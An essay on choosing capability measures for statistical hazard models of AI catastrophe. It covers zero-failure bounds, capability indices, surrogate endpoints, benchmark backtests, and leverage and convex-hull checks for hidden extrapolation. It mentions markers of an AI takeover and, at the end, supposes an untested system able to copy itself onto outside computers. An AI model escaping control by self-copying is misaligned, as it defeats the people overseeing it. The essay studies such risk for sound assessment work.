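# Choosing a capability measure for AI hazard models

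## What is a hazard model, and why does it need a measure of capability?

A hazard model is a statistical model of when an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Actuaries use such models for deaths, engineers for breakdowns and medical researchers for relapses. In the study of artificial intelligence (AI), the event is a catastrophe, such as an irreversible loss of human control over AI systems, and nobody has yet observed one. A modeller who thinks the danger grows with what AI systems can do needs a number to represent capability. The main candidates are the amount of computation used to train a system, its scores on benchmark tests, the length of the tasks it can finish, and its results on tests for dangerous abilities. The choice affects which past experience counts as evidence about a new system.

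### Hazard rates, exposure and covariates

The hazard rate, λ, is the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period (integrating λ, if it varies) gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability that the event happens during the period is 1 − e^(−H). The exponential comes from dividing the period into short steps and multiplying the chances that the event does not happen in each one. For steps of length dt, each chance is 1 − λ dt, and the product tends to e^(−H) as the steps shrink.

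The economist Li Gan (2026) gives a small example in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. A hazard rate of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard, H, of 0.12 and a probability of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. H and the probability are nearly equal at low values, but the gap between them grows as H rises. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to H = ln 4, or about 1.386, which exceeds the maximum probability of 1.

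Exposure is the amount of time or use during which the event could have happened, for instance system-years of deployment. A covariate is a measured quantity on which the modeller lets the hazard rate depend. The usual form is

λ = λ0 · exp(βx)

where x is the covariate, λ0 is the hazard rate at x = 0, and each further unit of x multiplies the rate by e^β. The form keeps the rate positive, and it also compounds mistakes. With β = 0.7 a system ten units above the baseline has about 1,100 times the baseline hazard; with β = 0.6 it has about 400 times. A common rule of thumb in statistics asks for ten observed events per covariate before anyone trusts a fitted β. For AI catastrophes the count is zero.

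The modeller also has to say which event the rate refers to, which is difficult. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a set of regulatory proposals called *How to pace the US frontier*. A note in it lists possible markers of an AI takeover. An early marker is that a chief executive can no longer turn off the company's own data centre, and a late one is that more than a billion people have died. The late markers may come well after governments have lost the power to intervene, but the early ones are vaguer and harder to agree on.

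The unit a hazard rate applies to may be a trained model, a deployed system or the whole frontier of AI development. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), which concerns the certification of AI systems, ties its failure bound to a single configuration, meaning one model version with fixed prompts, tools, memory and resource limits. Under that definition, adding a tool creates a new configuration that needs its own failure record. The AI Futures Project uses the company as its unit, giving the example of a cap of 1 percent existential risk per company per month. It compares this with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight-hours. A month has about 730 hours, so the cap is roughly 1.4 in 100,000 per company-hour, about 14,000 times the aviation figure. But if a company runs a great many copies of its systems at once, the same cap allows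 a far lower risk per copy-hour.

### What a record without accidents can support

Zero events still carry some information. Suppose n independent trials pass without a failure. If the true failure probability were p, the chance of so clean a record would be (1 − p)^n. The zero-failure bound at 95 percent confidence is the value U at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − U)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − U) = −2.996. For small U, ln(1 − U) is close to −U, so U is about 3/n. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the exact version for document-reading software, where bounding the error rate at one in a thousand requires about 2,995 error-free cases. The same argument applies to continuous exposure. The probability of a clean record over E system-years is e^(−λE), which falls to 5 percent at λ = 3/E.

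Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. The numerator is 3 at 95 percent confidence, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that allows other confidence levels. At 99 percent, the numerator is about 4.6. Supporting the aviation limit this way would require three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 system-years.

The bound is only as reliable as the record it is based on. When a drug trial reports no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. With AI, the records may also not be independent. Ten thousand copies of one model share the same weights and therefore the same flaws. If none of them has met the situation that triggers a flaw, their clean records are closer to one independent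 record than to ten thousand.

Even a sound bound on the hazard rate applies only to the kind of system whose record it was calculated from. Suppose weak systems have run for 30,000 system-years and a much stronger system for 100, all without a catastrophe. The weak systems' record bounds their hazard rate at 0.0001 a year, while the strong system's record bounds its rate at only 0.03. Pooling the two records gives a single bound of just under 0.0001, which makes the strong system look 300 times safer than its own record can support. Drug-safety practice avoids this mistake. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies the rule of three to subgroups by age and sex, where the sample size n has to be the size of the subgroup.

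Reliability engineers have long had to judge whether a system's safety record still applies after the system or its use changes. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) explains that engineers need such an argument when a product with a service history goes into a different environment, or into a more safety-critical role than its certificate covers. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) warns against putting the old system's data straight into Bayes' theorem, because this artificially reduces the uncertainty. It recommends using expert judgement to model the change itself, and the uncertainty about the change will often outweigh the information from the old data. Some results do allow a safe record to count as evidence after a change. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites work of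 this kind on self-driving vehicles, which assumes that the change is an improvement. A modeller can't make that assumption about a more capable AI system, because it may be better for its users and still be more dangerous.

A capability covariate is an attempt to model the change. If the strong system in the example stands five units above the weak ones, the weak systems' bound must be multiplied by e^(5β) before it applies to the strong system. With β = 0.7, the result is 0.0033 a year, well below the bound of 0.03 from the strong system's own hundred years. With β = 1.5, it is 0.18, so the strong system's own record gives the tighter bound. The two bounds are equal when β is about 1.14.

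A record with no events contains no information about the slope β, so β has to come from another source. When λ0 is zero, the probability of seeing no events is one, its maximum, whatever β is.

### Models that make the hazard a function of capability

In late 2026 Gan put a dependence on capability at the centre of four related papers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* deals with a single regulated laboratory. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competing laboratories and *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds rival countries, while *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) asks whether customers or capability research should give up the computing power that safety research needs. The hazard rate has the same structure throughout:

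λ(t) = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

F is capability, on an index from 0 to 1. A value of 0 is the "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates software engineering, and 1 is "top-expert-dominating AI", which outdoes the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The term h(F) is the state hazard, the danger per month of having a model of that capability in operation. The step hazard, k(F), is the danger per unit of capability gained, which comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Multiplying k(F) by the pace of progress, dF/dt, turns it into a monthly rate. Gan takes the distinction between state and step hazards from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. S is a stock of safety knowledge, scaled so that adding ln 2 to S halves the hazard.

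Capability alone therefore does not determine the hazard rate. A laboratory that slows down takes more months to cross the same levels, which increases the total state hazard but does not change the total step hazard. A pause stops the step hazard but not the state hazard, which safety research during the pause reduces.

Total risk also depends on whether the hazard is set for the whole industry or for each laboratory. In the model with competing laboratories, Gan divides a given industry hazard by the number of laboratories, so at a common research share the total hazard does not depend on how many there are. If each laboratory instead has its own fixed hazard, total risk rises in the calibrated cases as laboratories join.

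How steeply does the hazard climb with capability? Gan assumes that, on the path a laboratory follows at full speed, three quarters of the cumulative hazard lies in the upper half of the index. Let the hazard per unit of capability be b · e^(κF). The share above F = 1/2 is then

(e^κ − e^(κ/2)) / (e^κ − 1) = e^(κ/2) / (e^(κ/2) + 1)

Setting this share to 3/4 gives e^(κ/2) = 3, so κ = 2 ln 3, or about 2.2. The hazard density is then e^κ = 9 times as high at the top of the index as at the bottom. This ratio is sensitive to the share assumed for the upper half. For a share q, it is (q/(1 − q))², which is 2.25 at 60 percent and 81 at 90 percent.

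The hazard per month rises about 255-fold, rather than ninefold, because progress in the scenario speeds up 28-fold. Computing power keeps growing and better models do faster research, so each unit of capability near the top takes far less time to gain. The 255-fold figure includes the protection from 18 months of safety research. Without that protection, the state hazard at the top is about 1,200 times its value at the bottom.

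| Quantity in the full-speed scenario | Index 0 | Index 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard per unit of capability | 0.38 | 3.43 | 9 |
| Hazard per month, with safety knowledge | 0.0047 | 1.20 | about 255 |
| State hazard per month, without safety knowledge | 0.00235 | 2.82 | about 1,200 |

All three ratios describe the same scenario, so anyone who wants to borrow a slope from it has to check which ratio fits their question. The last ratio is the right one for a system that stays in use at a given level, with no credit for safety research.

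The overall height of the curve comes from a second 75 percent figure, unrelated to the first. It is the probability of catastrophe over the 18 months that the full-speed path takes from index 0 to index 1. Gan adopts it from the AI Futures Project, which offered it "for the sake of example" as something that imagined risk assessors might conclude. In the same example, a regime of risk assessments lowers the probability to about 40 percent. Gan represents that regime as a 12-month pause at the start, with computing power held constant, and solves for the productivity of safety research that would produce this reduction. At that productivity, a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Twelve months cut the remaining cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. The pause itself adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511, which corresponds to a 40 percent probability of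 catastrophe.

None of these inputs is a measurement, and Gan calls the magnitudes "judgments, not estimates". He notes that other forecasters and surveys of AI researchers give much lower probabilities, and several of the papers repeat their results with a total risk of 25 percent. Lowering the total risk to that level cuts every hazard to about a fifth but leaves the slope, κ, unchanged. The two are separate judgements, and only the slope matters for comparing a new system with older ones.

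A more basic problem is that no instrument measures the index. Its end points are defined in words, and the definitions vary. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the lower milestone is the automation of machine learning engineering, which is narrower than automating software engineering in general. Between the end points, the scale comes from the assumed growth path, so F = 1/2 is the level that path reaches after 15.1 months. Replacing each value of F with its square would keep both milestones in place, but the upper half of the new index would contain about 53 percent of the hazard instead of 75 percent.

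Existing systems do not help calibrate the scale. The AI Futures Project team's median forecasts put the Automated Coder between 2027 and 2030, so today's systems fall below zero on the index. Gan lets a lagging country start below zero, at −0.058, but sets its hazard to zero until it reaches the milestone. If the same convention applied to all systems, every recorded accident to date would have occurred at a capability level where the model assumes zero hazard.

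The AI Futures Project suggests that regulators could track capability with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score per model that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. Gan gives no rule for converting such a score, or any other measurement, into a value of F, so a regulator who knew a new system's score could not tell whether its F was 0.2 or 0.6. Gan's formulas imply a full-speed hazard of about 0.02 a month when F is 0.2 and about 0.18 a month when F is 0.6.

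## What makes one measure of capability better than another?

Gan's index F drives the hazard by definition, but nobody can measure it, so anyone modelling real systems needs a proxy. A good proxy rises when the danger rises, and once it is known, little else about capability would change the hazard estimate. It also has to be available for both old systems and unreleased ones, and it has to describe the whole system people use, not only the model inside it.

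### When a proxy captures enough

Medical statisticians have worked on a similar problem for decades. A trial may need ten years to show whether a drug prolongs life, so researchers often measure something that responds sooner, such as the size of a tumour, and call it a surrogate endpoint. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for relying on one. *Informed decision-making*, a review of the methods that followed, writes it in terms of the hazard rate:

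λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S)

Here λ is the hazard rate of the outcome that matters, S is the surrogate's history up to time t, and Z is the treatment. Given S, the treatment provides no further information about the hazard rate. Prentice also required S to predict the outcome, so that λ(t | S) differs from λ(t).

In a hazard model for AI, S is the capability measure and Z is any other fact about what a system can do, such as its skill at hacking. If the condition holds, two systems with the same value of S have the same hazard as far as capability is concerned, so a clean year from one counts fully as evidence about the other. If the condition fails, the model may give that year too much weight. Suppose that skill at hacking multiplies the hazard by five and S does not reflect it. A thousand clean system-years from systems without the skill put an upper bound of 0.003 a year on their hazard rate.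 For a system with the skill, the same record supports only a weaker bound of 0.015 a year, even though S has the same value for both.

Few surrogates meet the condition exactly. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard", and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as important in concept but of limited use in practice. Drug researchers can at least check a surrogate against recorded deaths. With no catastrophes on record, an AI modeller can only run a weaker test of how much other capability measurements improve predictions of observed outcomes once the chosen measure is in the model.

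### What order alone can support

Other things equal, a higher value of the measure should mean a higher hazard, because the form λ0 · exp(βx) can only rise with x or only fall with it. If the hazard never falls as x rises, every system at or above level x has a hazard rate of at least λ(x), so the records of all these systems can be combined to bound λ(x), even if β is unknown. If they have run for a total of E system-years without an incident, the upper bound on λ(x) is 3/E.

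So experience with strong systems is evidence about weak ones, but not the other way round. In the earlier example of 30,000 weak system-years and 100 strong ones, a bound on the weak systems' hazard can use all 30,100 years, while a bound on the strong systems' hazard can use only 100. If a new system ranks above everything yet deployed, there is no exposure to use, and the ranking alone gives no bound on its hazard. Extrapolating from weaker systems requires an estimate of how quickly hazard changes with capability, which is meaningless until the modeller decides how far apart two systems are.

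### The same order, different distances

Measures that rank systems identically can disagree completely about the distances between them. In *General capability – and capabilities generally – have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lewis (2026) argues that no current measure of AI capability is an interval scale. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius for temperature, a step of one unit is the same amount everywhere. If one person scores six out of ten on a maths test and another scores four, the scores suggest that the first person is better at maths, but they don't show that this person is 50 percent better.

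Lewis illustrates the problem with the time horizons of two Anthropic models. A time horizon here is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes. In minutes, the increase is 426, which is more than the whole distance from zero to Opus 4.5. In doublings, the increase is about 1.3, while the distance from a one-minute horizon to Opus 4.5 is about 8.2. Opus 4.6 is ahead on both scales, but Lewis finds it hard to believe that a minor version change improved capability by as much as the scale in minutes implies.

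Other measures use other conventions to set the distance between scores. Elo ratings, which began in chess, base it on the chance of winning. A competitor who improves from a 50 percent chance of beating an opponent to 73 percent, and then to 88 percent against the same opponent, has made two equal gains in Elo, but not necessarily in any skill other than winning. Distance on the Epoch Capabilities Index depends on the shape of the curve that Epoch AI assumes between ability and test score.

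A hazard model does not need the true scale of capability, if there is one. It needs a scale on which equal steps multiply the hazard by equal amounts. But this is a fact about the hazard, and a record without events says nothing about it. Suppose two modellers agree that the hazard at a two-hour horizon is double the hazard at one hour. One believes that it doubles whenever the horizon doubles, the other that it doubles with every added hour. Taking the hazard at one hour as 1, their models give:

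| Time horizon | Hazard doubles with each doubling | Hazard doubles with each added hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 | 1 |
| 2 hours | 2 | 2 |
| 4 hours | 4 | 8 |
| 8 hours | 8 | 128 |
| 16 hours | 16 | 32,768 |

If the hazard rate at a one-hour horizon is one in a million per system-year, one model predicts a rate of 0.000016 at 16 hours and the other predicts 0.033, which is 2,048 times as high. Data from the range where the models roughly agree would hardly help to distinguish them. At 1.5 hours, they predict hazards of 1.5 and 1.41 times the one-hour rate, a difference of about 6 percent. The relative error of a count of n events is about 1/√n, so separating the two predictions by two standard errors would take about 1,100 events at that horizon, even if the modellers knew the one-hour hazard exactly.

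*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a companion post on the same forum, recommends tracking milestones or zones of capability instead of reducing them to a number. A hazard model can follow this advice by giving each zone its own hazard rate, without assuming anything about the distance between zones. But when a system enters a new zone, the model has no exposure there from which to estimate the rate, so it has to leave the hazard unbounded or extrapolate from other zones using an assumed slope.

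### What belongs in other terms

"Other things equal" matters because stronger systems usually come with other changes. *Capabilities* are what a system can do and propensities are what it tends to do, as *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) puts it. The two also behave differently in a model. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard formula in psychological testing for the chance that a system succeeds at a task:

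P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's capability, b the difficulty of the task, and a how sharply success depends on the gap between them. More capability always helps. For propensities they multiply two such curves, one rising at a lower limit and one falling at an upper limit, so that success is likely only in a band between the two. One of their examples is a choice between a certain $10, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so a very cautious system and a reckless one both choose badly.

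Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then pushed six families of language models towards or away from four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, being introverted, and making claims about things the model does not know. Propensity estimates from one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either did alone. The experiment supports giving propensity a separate term, but it doesn't help estimate that term's value for hazards, because none of the four is a tendency to cause harm.

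European regulators already look at more than capability. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also makes developers examine propensities and affordances, which are the things a deployment allows a model to do. A simple hazard model with separate terms might be

λ = λ0 · e^(βx) · p · (1 − s)

where p is the propensity, here the share of opportunities for harm that the system takes, and s is the share of harmful attempts that safeguards stop. Exposure is not part of this rate and needs a figure of its own.

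Suppose a new system is capable enough to quadruple the hazard, but better training halves p and better safeguards raise s from 0.5 to 0.9. The hazard per system-year falls to 0.4 times its old value (4 × 0.5 × 0.2). A modeller who left out p and s would conclude that capability makes systems safer. If the developer also runs twenty times as many copies, the total hazard rises eightfold. If someone steals the model and runs it without safeguards, s drops to zero and each stolen copy is ten times as hazardous as a protected one, although its capability hasn't changed.

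The terms may not be as separate as they are in the formula. A more capable system may find more ways around its safeguards, in which case s depends on x. Test scores can also mix the terms, because a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that cannot do it. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues list this kind of confusion among the faults of existing propensity tests.

### Scores for old systems, new systems and deployed systems

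Any exposure without a capability value drops out of the record, so a measure is better when its values are available for more models. This counts against measures that need many tests. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, began with 548 model configurations on a public leaderboard, each a model at one reasoning or effort setting. Only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study, and training compute figures were available for only 58 models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, partly avoids this problem by combining results that others have already published, which gives a much longer series of scores for past models.

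A developer knows a new model's training compute before training it but can run benchmarks only afterwards, so an early estimate of its scores has to come from the compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested this approach by predicting the results of the model trained with the most compute in a series from those trained with less. The forecasts were useful as long as the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. The relation between compute and scores can also shift between generations of models. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used older models to estimate the scores that the best models reach at a given level of compute, then checked the estimates on later models. The estimates held up well on four of six tasks, but in mathematical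 reasoning the attainable score kept rising at the same compute.

Even a complete and timely measure may describe only the model, when capability also depends on the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simple harness on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, and it solved about 33 percent of the problems. The best public result with the same model, in a more elaborate harness, was 62.2 percent. Training compute is identical in both cases, so a hazard model that uses it as the covariate would treat them as one system. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) says developers should also assess the surrounding software and the computing power available while a model runs.

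*Frontier Lag* (2026) points out that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses each model's highest score on a benchmark across the settings tried. This suits a regulator worried about what a determined user could get out of a model, but it works less well for recording past exposure. If most people ran the model at a low effort setting, assigning its best score to all their hours of use would make it look as though the world had long, safe experience with a capability it had seldom used.

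### How the measures compared in a backtest

Pimpale and colleagues made an early direct comparison of four measures, testing how well each predicted the scores of 38 language models on six benchmarks. The benchmarks covered following instructions, reasoning, mathematics, science and general knowledge. One measure was the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. Another was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers. The other two were release date and the logarithm of training compute, adjusted for models trained on more data than was optimal for their size.

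Pimpale and colleagues tested how well each measure predicted the benchmark scores of newer models. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. For each measure, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating it to benchmark scores in the oldest group and used the curve to predict scores in the second. They then fitted the curve on the first two groups to predict the third, and on the first three to predict the fourth. When predicting a benchmark, they left that benchmark out of the principal component. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error (root mean square) was 0.068 for the principal component, 0.080 for Elo, 0.102 for compute and 0.146 for release date.

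They also tested whole forecasting paths that started from only a model's compute or release date. Some paths predicted the benchmark score directly. Others first predicted the Elo rating or the principal component, then used that prediction to estimate the score. These tests included only frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model, or no model with less compute, had beaten.

| Intermediate step | Error starting from compute | Error starting from release date |
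|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Release date was the worst of the four measures in the direct test, yet the two best paths started from it. The change of sample probably explains much of this. Companies release small, weak models alongside their strongest ones, so release date is a poor indicator of ability across all models. Among frontier models, it reflects both the growth in compute and the improvement in methods. The two tests also suit different purposes. A regulator with a finished system can measure it, so the direct test is the relevant one. Someone estimating next year's hazard has to predict the measure first, so a measure that is informative but hard to predict may do worse than a cruder one.

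The results are weaker evidence about hazard than the ranking suggests. Pimpale and colleagues predicted benchmark scores rather than harm, which favours a measure made from other benchmark scores because it can reflect skill at multiple-choice questions that has no bearing on catastrophe. The samples were small, especially in the path test, and some test windows covered only two months. Almost all the models came from a period when progress depended mainly on larger training runs. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might not hold for the models then just arriving, which spend more computing power reasoning before they answer.

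Zhu's comparison uses a leaderboard from July 2026, well into the period of reasoning models. It hides one benchmark at a time and predicts it from the others. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work or the use of tools over many steps. For these four, predictions from release date and scale alone had a typical error of 0.741 standard deviations of the score. Using a plain average of the other benchmarks cut the error to 0.474, and using three statistical factors cut it to 0.433. The average therefore captures most, but not all, of the information the other benchmarks provide about a new one. The factors' advantage over the average is small and depends on the prediction method. With methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data worse, the average did better than the factors.

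The first of Zhu's three factors did badly on its own, with an error of 0.950. This is consistent with the good result for the first principal component in 2025, because Zhu's factors overlapped and general ability was probably spread across all three. Two indices with similar names can therefore be very different covariates. Zhu's test also ignored dates when dividing the configurations into five groups, so newer models could help predict older ones.

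A single number derived from benchmarks may also track something other than ability. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor on an older leaderboard was largely a proxy for model size. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores, allowing for measurement error. It predicted held-out benchmarks more accurately than methods that relate capability to size without allowing for such error.

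On Zhu's newer leaderboard, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the dominant factor. A hazard model that uses an index so closely tied to release date needs good data on safeguards and deployment over the same years. Otherwise, the model may attribute changes in the hazard to capability when they came from stronger safeguards or wider use.

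## How can a new system look familiar when it is not?

A hazard model's observed range is the set of covariate values at which there is past exposure. With several covariates, the range is the set of combinations of values that have occurred. For a new system inside the range, the model can estimate the hazard from the safety records of systems with similar values.

When a proxy does not meet Prentice's condition for surrogates, systems with the same proxy value, x, can differ in the underlying capability, z, that drives the hazard. A new system's x may then fall within the observed range while its z falls outside it, which makes a prediction for that system a hidden extrapolation.

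### Six hundred safe years

Suppose several earlier systems all score 70 on a test and have z = 5. Together they have run for 600 system-years without a catastrophe, so the zero-failure bound on their hazard rate is 3/600, or 0.005 a year. A new system also scores 70, but its z is 8. The modeller sees only the score, so reports the same bound for the new system.

The bound that really carries over depends on how steeply the hazard rises with z:

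| Hazard multiplier per unit of z | Multiplier over three units | Bound for the new system, per year | Corresponding chance of catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 8 | 0.04 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 27 | 0.135 | 12.6% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 99.3% |

The modeller's figure is right only if z makes no difference to the hazard. If the hazard triples with each unit of z, the bound that the old record supports is 27 times as high, and if it rises tenfold with each unit, the record rules out almost nothing.

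More experience of the same kind would make the reported number look better supported without shrinking its relative error. After 6,000 clean years at z = 5, the modeller would report 0.0005, but with a tripling hazard the supportable bound would be 0.0135, still 27 times as high.

The size of the error depends on which systems produced the exposure at that score. Suppose that 60 of the 600 years came from systems with z = 8 and the rest from systems with z = 5, and that the hazard triples per unit of z. If h is the upper bound on the hazard rate at z = 5, then 540h + 60 × 27h = 3, which gives h = 0.00139 and a rate of 0.0375 at z = 8. The modeller's figure is too low by a factor of 7.5 instead of 27. The worst case is a new system with a higher z than any past system with its score. This could realistically happen because a new system is not a random draw from the systems that share its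 score. Its developers may have used newer methods or worked on abilities that the test doesn't cover.

### A measure that leaves something out

A new system can get the same score as an old one but pose a different hazard if the score averages skills that affect the hazard differently. Suppose x is the average of a knowledge score and a planning score, and the hazard depends only on planning. An old system with 9 for knowledge and 5 for planning averages 7. A new system with 6 for knowledge and 8 for planning also averages 7, even though its higher planning score changes the hazard.

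Someone has already measured both skills in this case, so the modeller can easily fix the problem by entering the scores separately, which shows that no past system had a planning score of 8. If nobody had tested planning, rearranging the data would not distinguish the two systems.

### A test without hard enough questions

A ceiling effect is the failure of a test to separate systems that all score near its maximum. The standard formula for test success, introduced earlier with propensities, shows how it arises. Take a test of 100 questions, all of difficulty b = 1, with the sharpness a also set to 1. The expected scores are:

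| Underlying capability z | Expected score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 73.1 |
| 5 | 98.2 |
| 8 | 99.9 |

Raising z from 2 to 5 adds 25 marks, while raising it from 5 to 8 adds fewer than two. If the hazard triples per unit of z, each increase multiplies it by 27. Chance also matters more at the top. The system with z = 5 answers every question correctly about one time in six, and when it does, the stronger system cannot score higher.

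Unlike an omitted skill, a ceiling leaves the ranking of systems right on average and can be removed with harder questions of the same kind. On questions of difficulty 6.5, the systems with z = 5 and z = 8 would score about 18 and 82. Until someone writes those questions, a near-perfect score gives a modeller only a lower limit on z, and so no upper limit on the hazard.

### Familiar values in a new combination

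A system can also be new when every one of its scores is familiar. Suppose six past systems, A to F, have the following scores for hacking and planning:

| System | Hacking | Planning | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8 | 0.50 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 0.50 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 0.50 |
| E | 8 | 1 | 0.50 |
| F | 9 | 2 | 0.50 |
| New system | 8 | 8 | 3.17 |

Some past systems have scored 8 for hacking and others have scored 8 for planning, but the new system is the first to score 8 for both. If a catastrophe requires both skills, the lower of the two scores limits the danger. That lower score is at most 6 for any past system and 8 for the new one. Ecologists face the same problem when they predict where a species can live. Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014), in *Here be dragons*, point out that most of their field's methods check each covariate's range separately, and so miss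 new combinations of values that are each within range.

Regression textbooks reserve the name "hidden extrapolation" for this case, and the usual check for it is the leverage in the last column. Write each system as a row x = (1, hacking, planning), where the 1 stands for the model's constant term, and stack the rows of the past systems into a matrix X. The leverage of any system, old or new, is

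h = x′(X′X)⁻¹x

The matrix X′X records how widely the past values spread and how they vary together. Inverting it gives a distance more weight in directions where past systems barely differ. In ordinary linear regression, the variance of a fitted value is the leverage h times the variance of the noise, so the data constrain the prediction less where leverage is high. *Leverage*, a set of lecture notes from Dalhousie University, classifies a new case as an extrapolation if its leverage exceeds the largest in the data set.

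For the six systems above, the formula reduces to

h = 1/6 + s²/12 + d²/196

where s is the sum of the two scores minus its average of 10, and d is the hacking score minus the planning score. Past sums run only from 8 to 12, while the differences run from −7 to 7, so an unusual sum weighs far more than an unusual difference. For system A, s is −1 and d is −7, which gives 0.50. For the new system, s is 6 and d is 0, which gives 3.17, more than six times the largest past value.

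The Dalhousie notes give a real example using the density and moisture of ten wooden beams. One beam has the highest leverage, 0.604, because its density and moisture are both low, while in the other beams a low value of one usually comes with a high value of the other. Neither of its values is the lowest of the ten. Leverage also depends on which terms the model contains. Adding the square of moisture as a third predictor raises another beam's leverage from 0.15 to 0.62, although its measurements are the same.

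The political scientists King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, recommend testing instead whether the new case lies inside the convex hull of the data. With one variable, the hull is the range from the lowest value to the highest. With two, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points on a graph. In general, a case lies inside the hull if it equals some weighted average of past cases, with no negative weights and with weights that sum to one. King and Zeng use linear programming to check whether such weights exist, which takes a computer seconds even with many variables and doesn't require working out the shape of the hull. The two-skill example can be checked by hand. The new system's scores sum to 16 and no past system's scores sum to more than 12, so no weighted average of past systems can equal the new one, and it lies outside the hull.

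King and Zeng applied the test to research on the effects of democracy. Estimating what would have happened if Canada had become an autocracy in 1996 requires extrapolation, because no autocracy in the data was similar enough to Canada in other respects. The same question about Poland in 1990 can be answered without extrapolation. King and Zeng then switched every full democracy in the data to an autocracy and every autocracy to a full democracy. Of the 5,814 resulting cases, each a country in a particular year, only 28.4 percent fell inside the hull.

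Respecting such a boundary can improve predictions. Conn, Johnson and Boveng (2015), in *On Extrapolating Past the Range of Observed Data When Making Statistical Predictions*, simulated animal populations in 100 landscapes of 900 cells, with surveys of 45 cells in each landscape. When the surveys favoured cells near a central base, two of the three kinds of model they fitted overestimated the total number of animals by about 30 percent on average. When they limited the estimates to cells that passed an extended version of the leverage check, the average error was close to zero. The extended version compares the variances of a fitted model's predictions, which cannot be calculated from a record without events alone. The basic leverage check and the hull test need only the covariates, so a modeller can use both before any catastrophe has occurred.

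These checks don't use outcomes, so they also don't account for exposure, the time each system has run. Suppose a seventh system, with scores of 9 and 9, once ran for a week. The new system, at 8 and 8, now lies on the straight line between D and this seventh system, so it is inside the hull. Its leverage falls to 0.50, below the seventh system's 0.85, so it also passes that check. But a week without incident, by itself, bounds the hazard rate only at 156 a year. *Everything all at once* (2025), a paper on exposure to mixtures of pesticides, notes that regions inside a hull may contain little or no data. King and Zeng therefore add a measure of distance, the average difference between two cases across all variables, with each difference taken as a share of that variable's range. For a hazard model, the useful figure is the number of system-years within a short distance of the new system,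 rather than the number of systems.

Combining the scores into an index before running the checks can keep the checks from detecting an unfamiliar system. In the six-system example, the first principal component is the difference between the hacking and planning scores, which accounts for 94 percent of the variation. The new system has a difference of zero, in the middle of the past values. A plain average would have shown that the system was unusual, because its average is 8 and the highest past average is 6. But if past systems had been good at both skills or bad at both, the unfamiliar combination would be uneven, such as 9 and 2, and its average would look ordinary.

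### Dimensions nobody measured

Suppose a different new system scores 5 for hacking and 5 for planning. It lies halfway between C and D, well inside the hull. Its leverage is 1/6, the lowest possible value with six past systems. It is also the first system that can copy itself onto outside computers, but nobody has tested for this ability. Both checks give the same result whether or not the system has it, because neither x nor X includes it.

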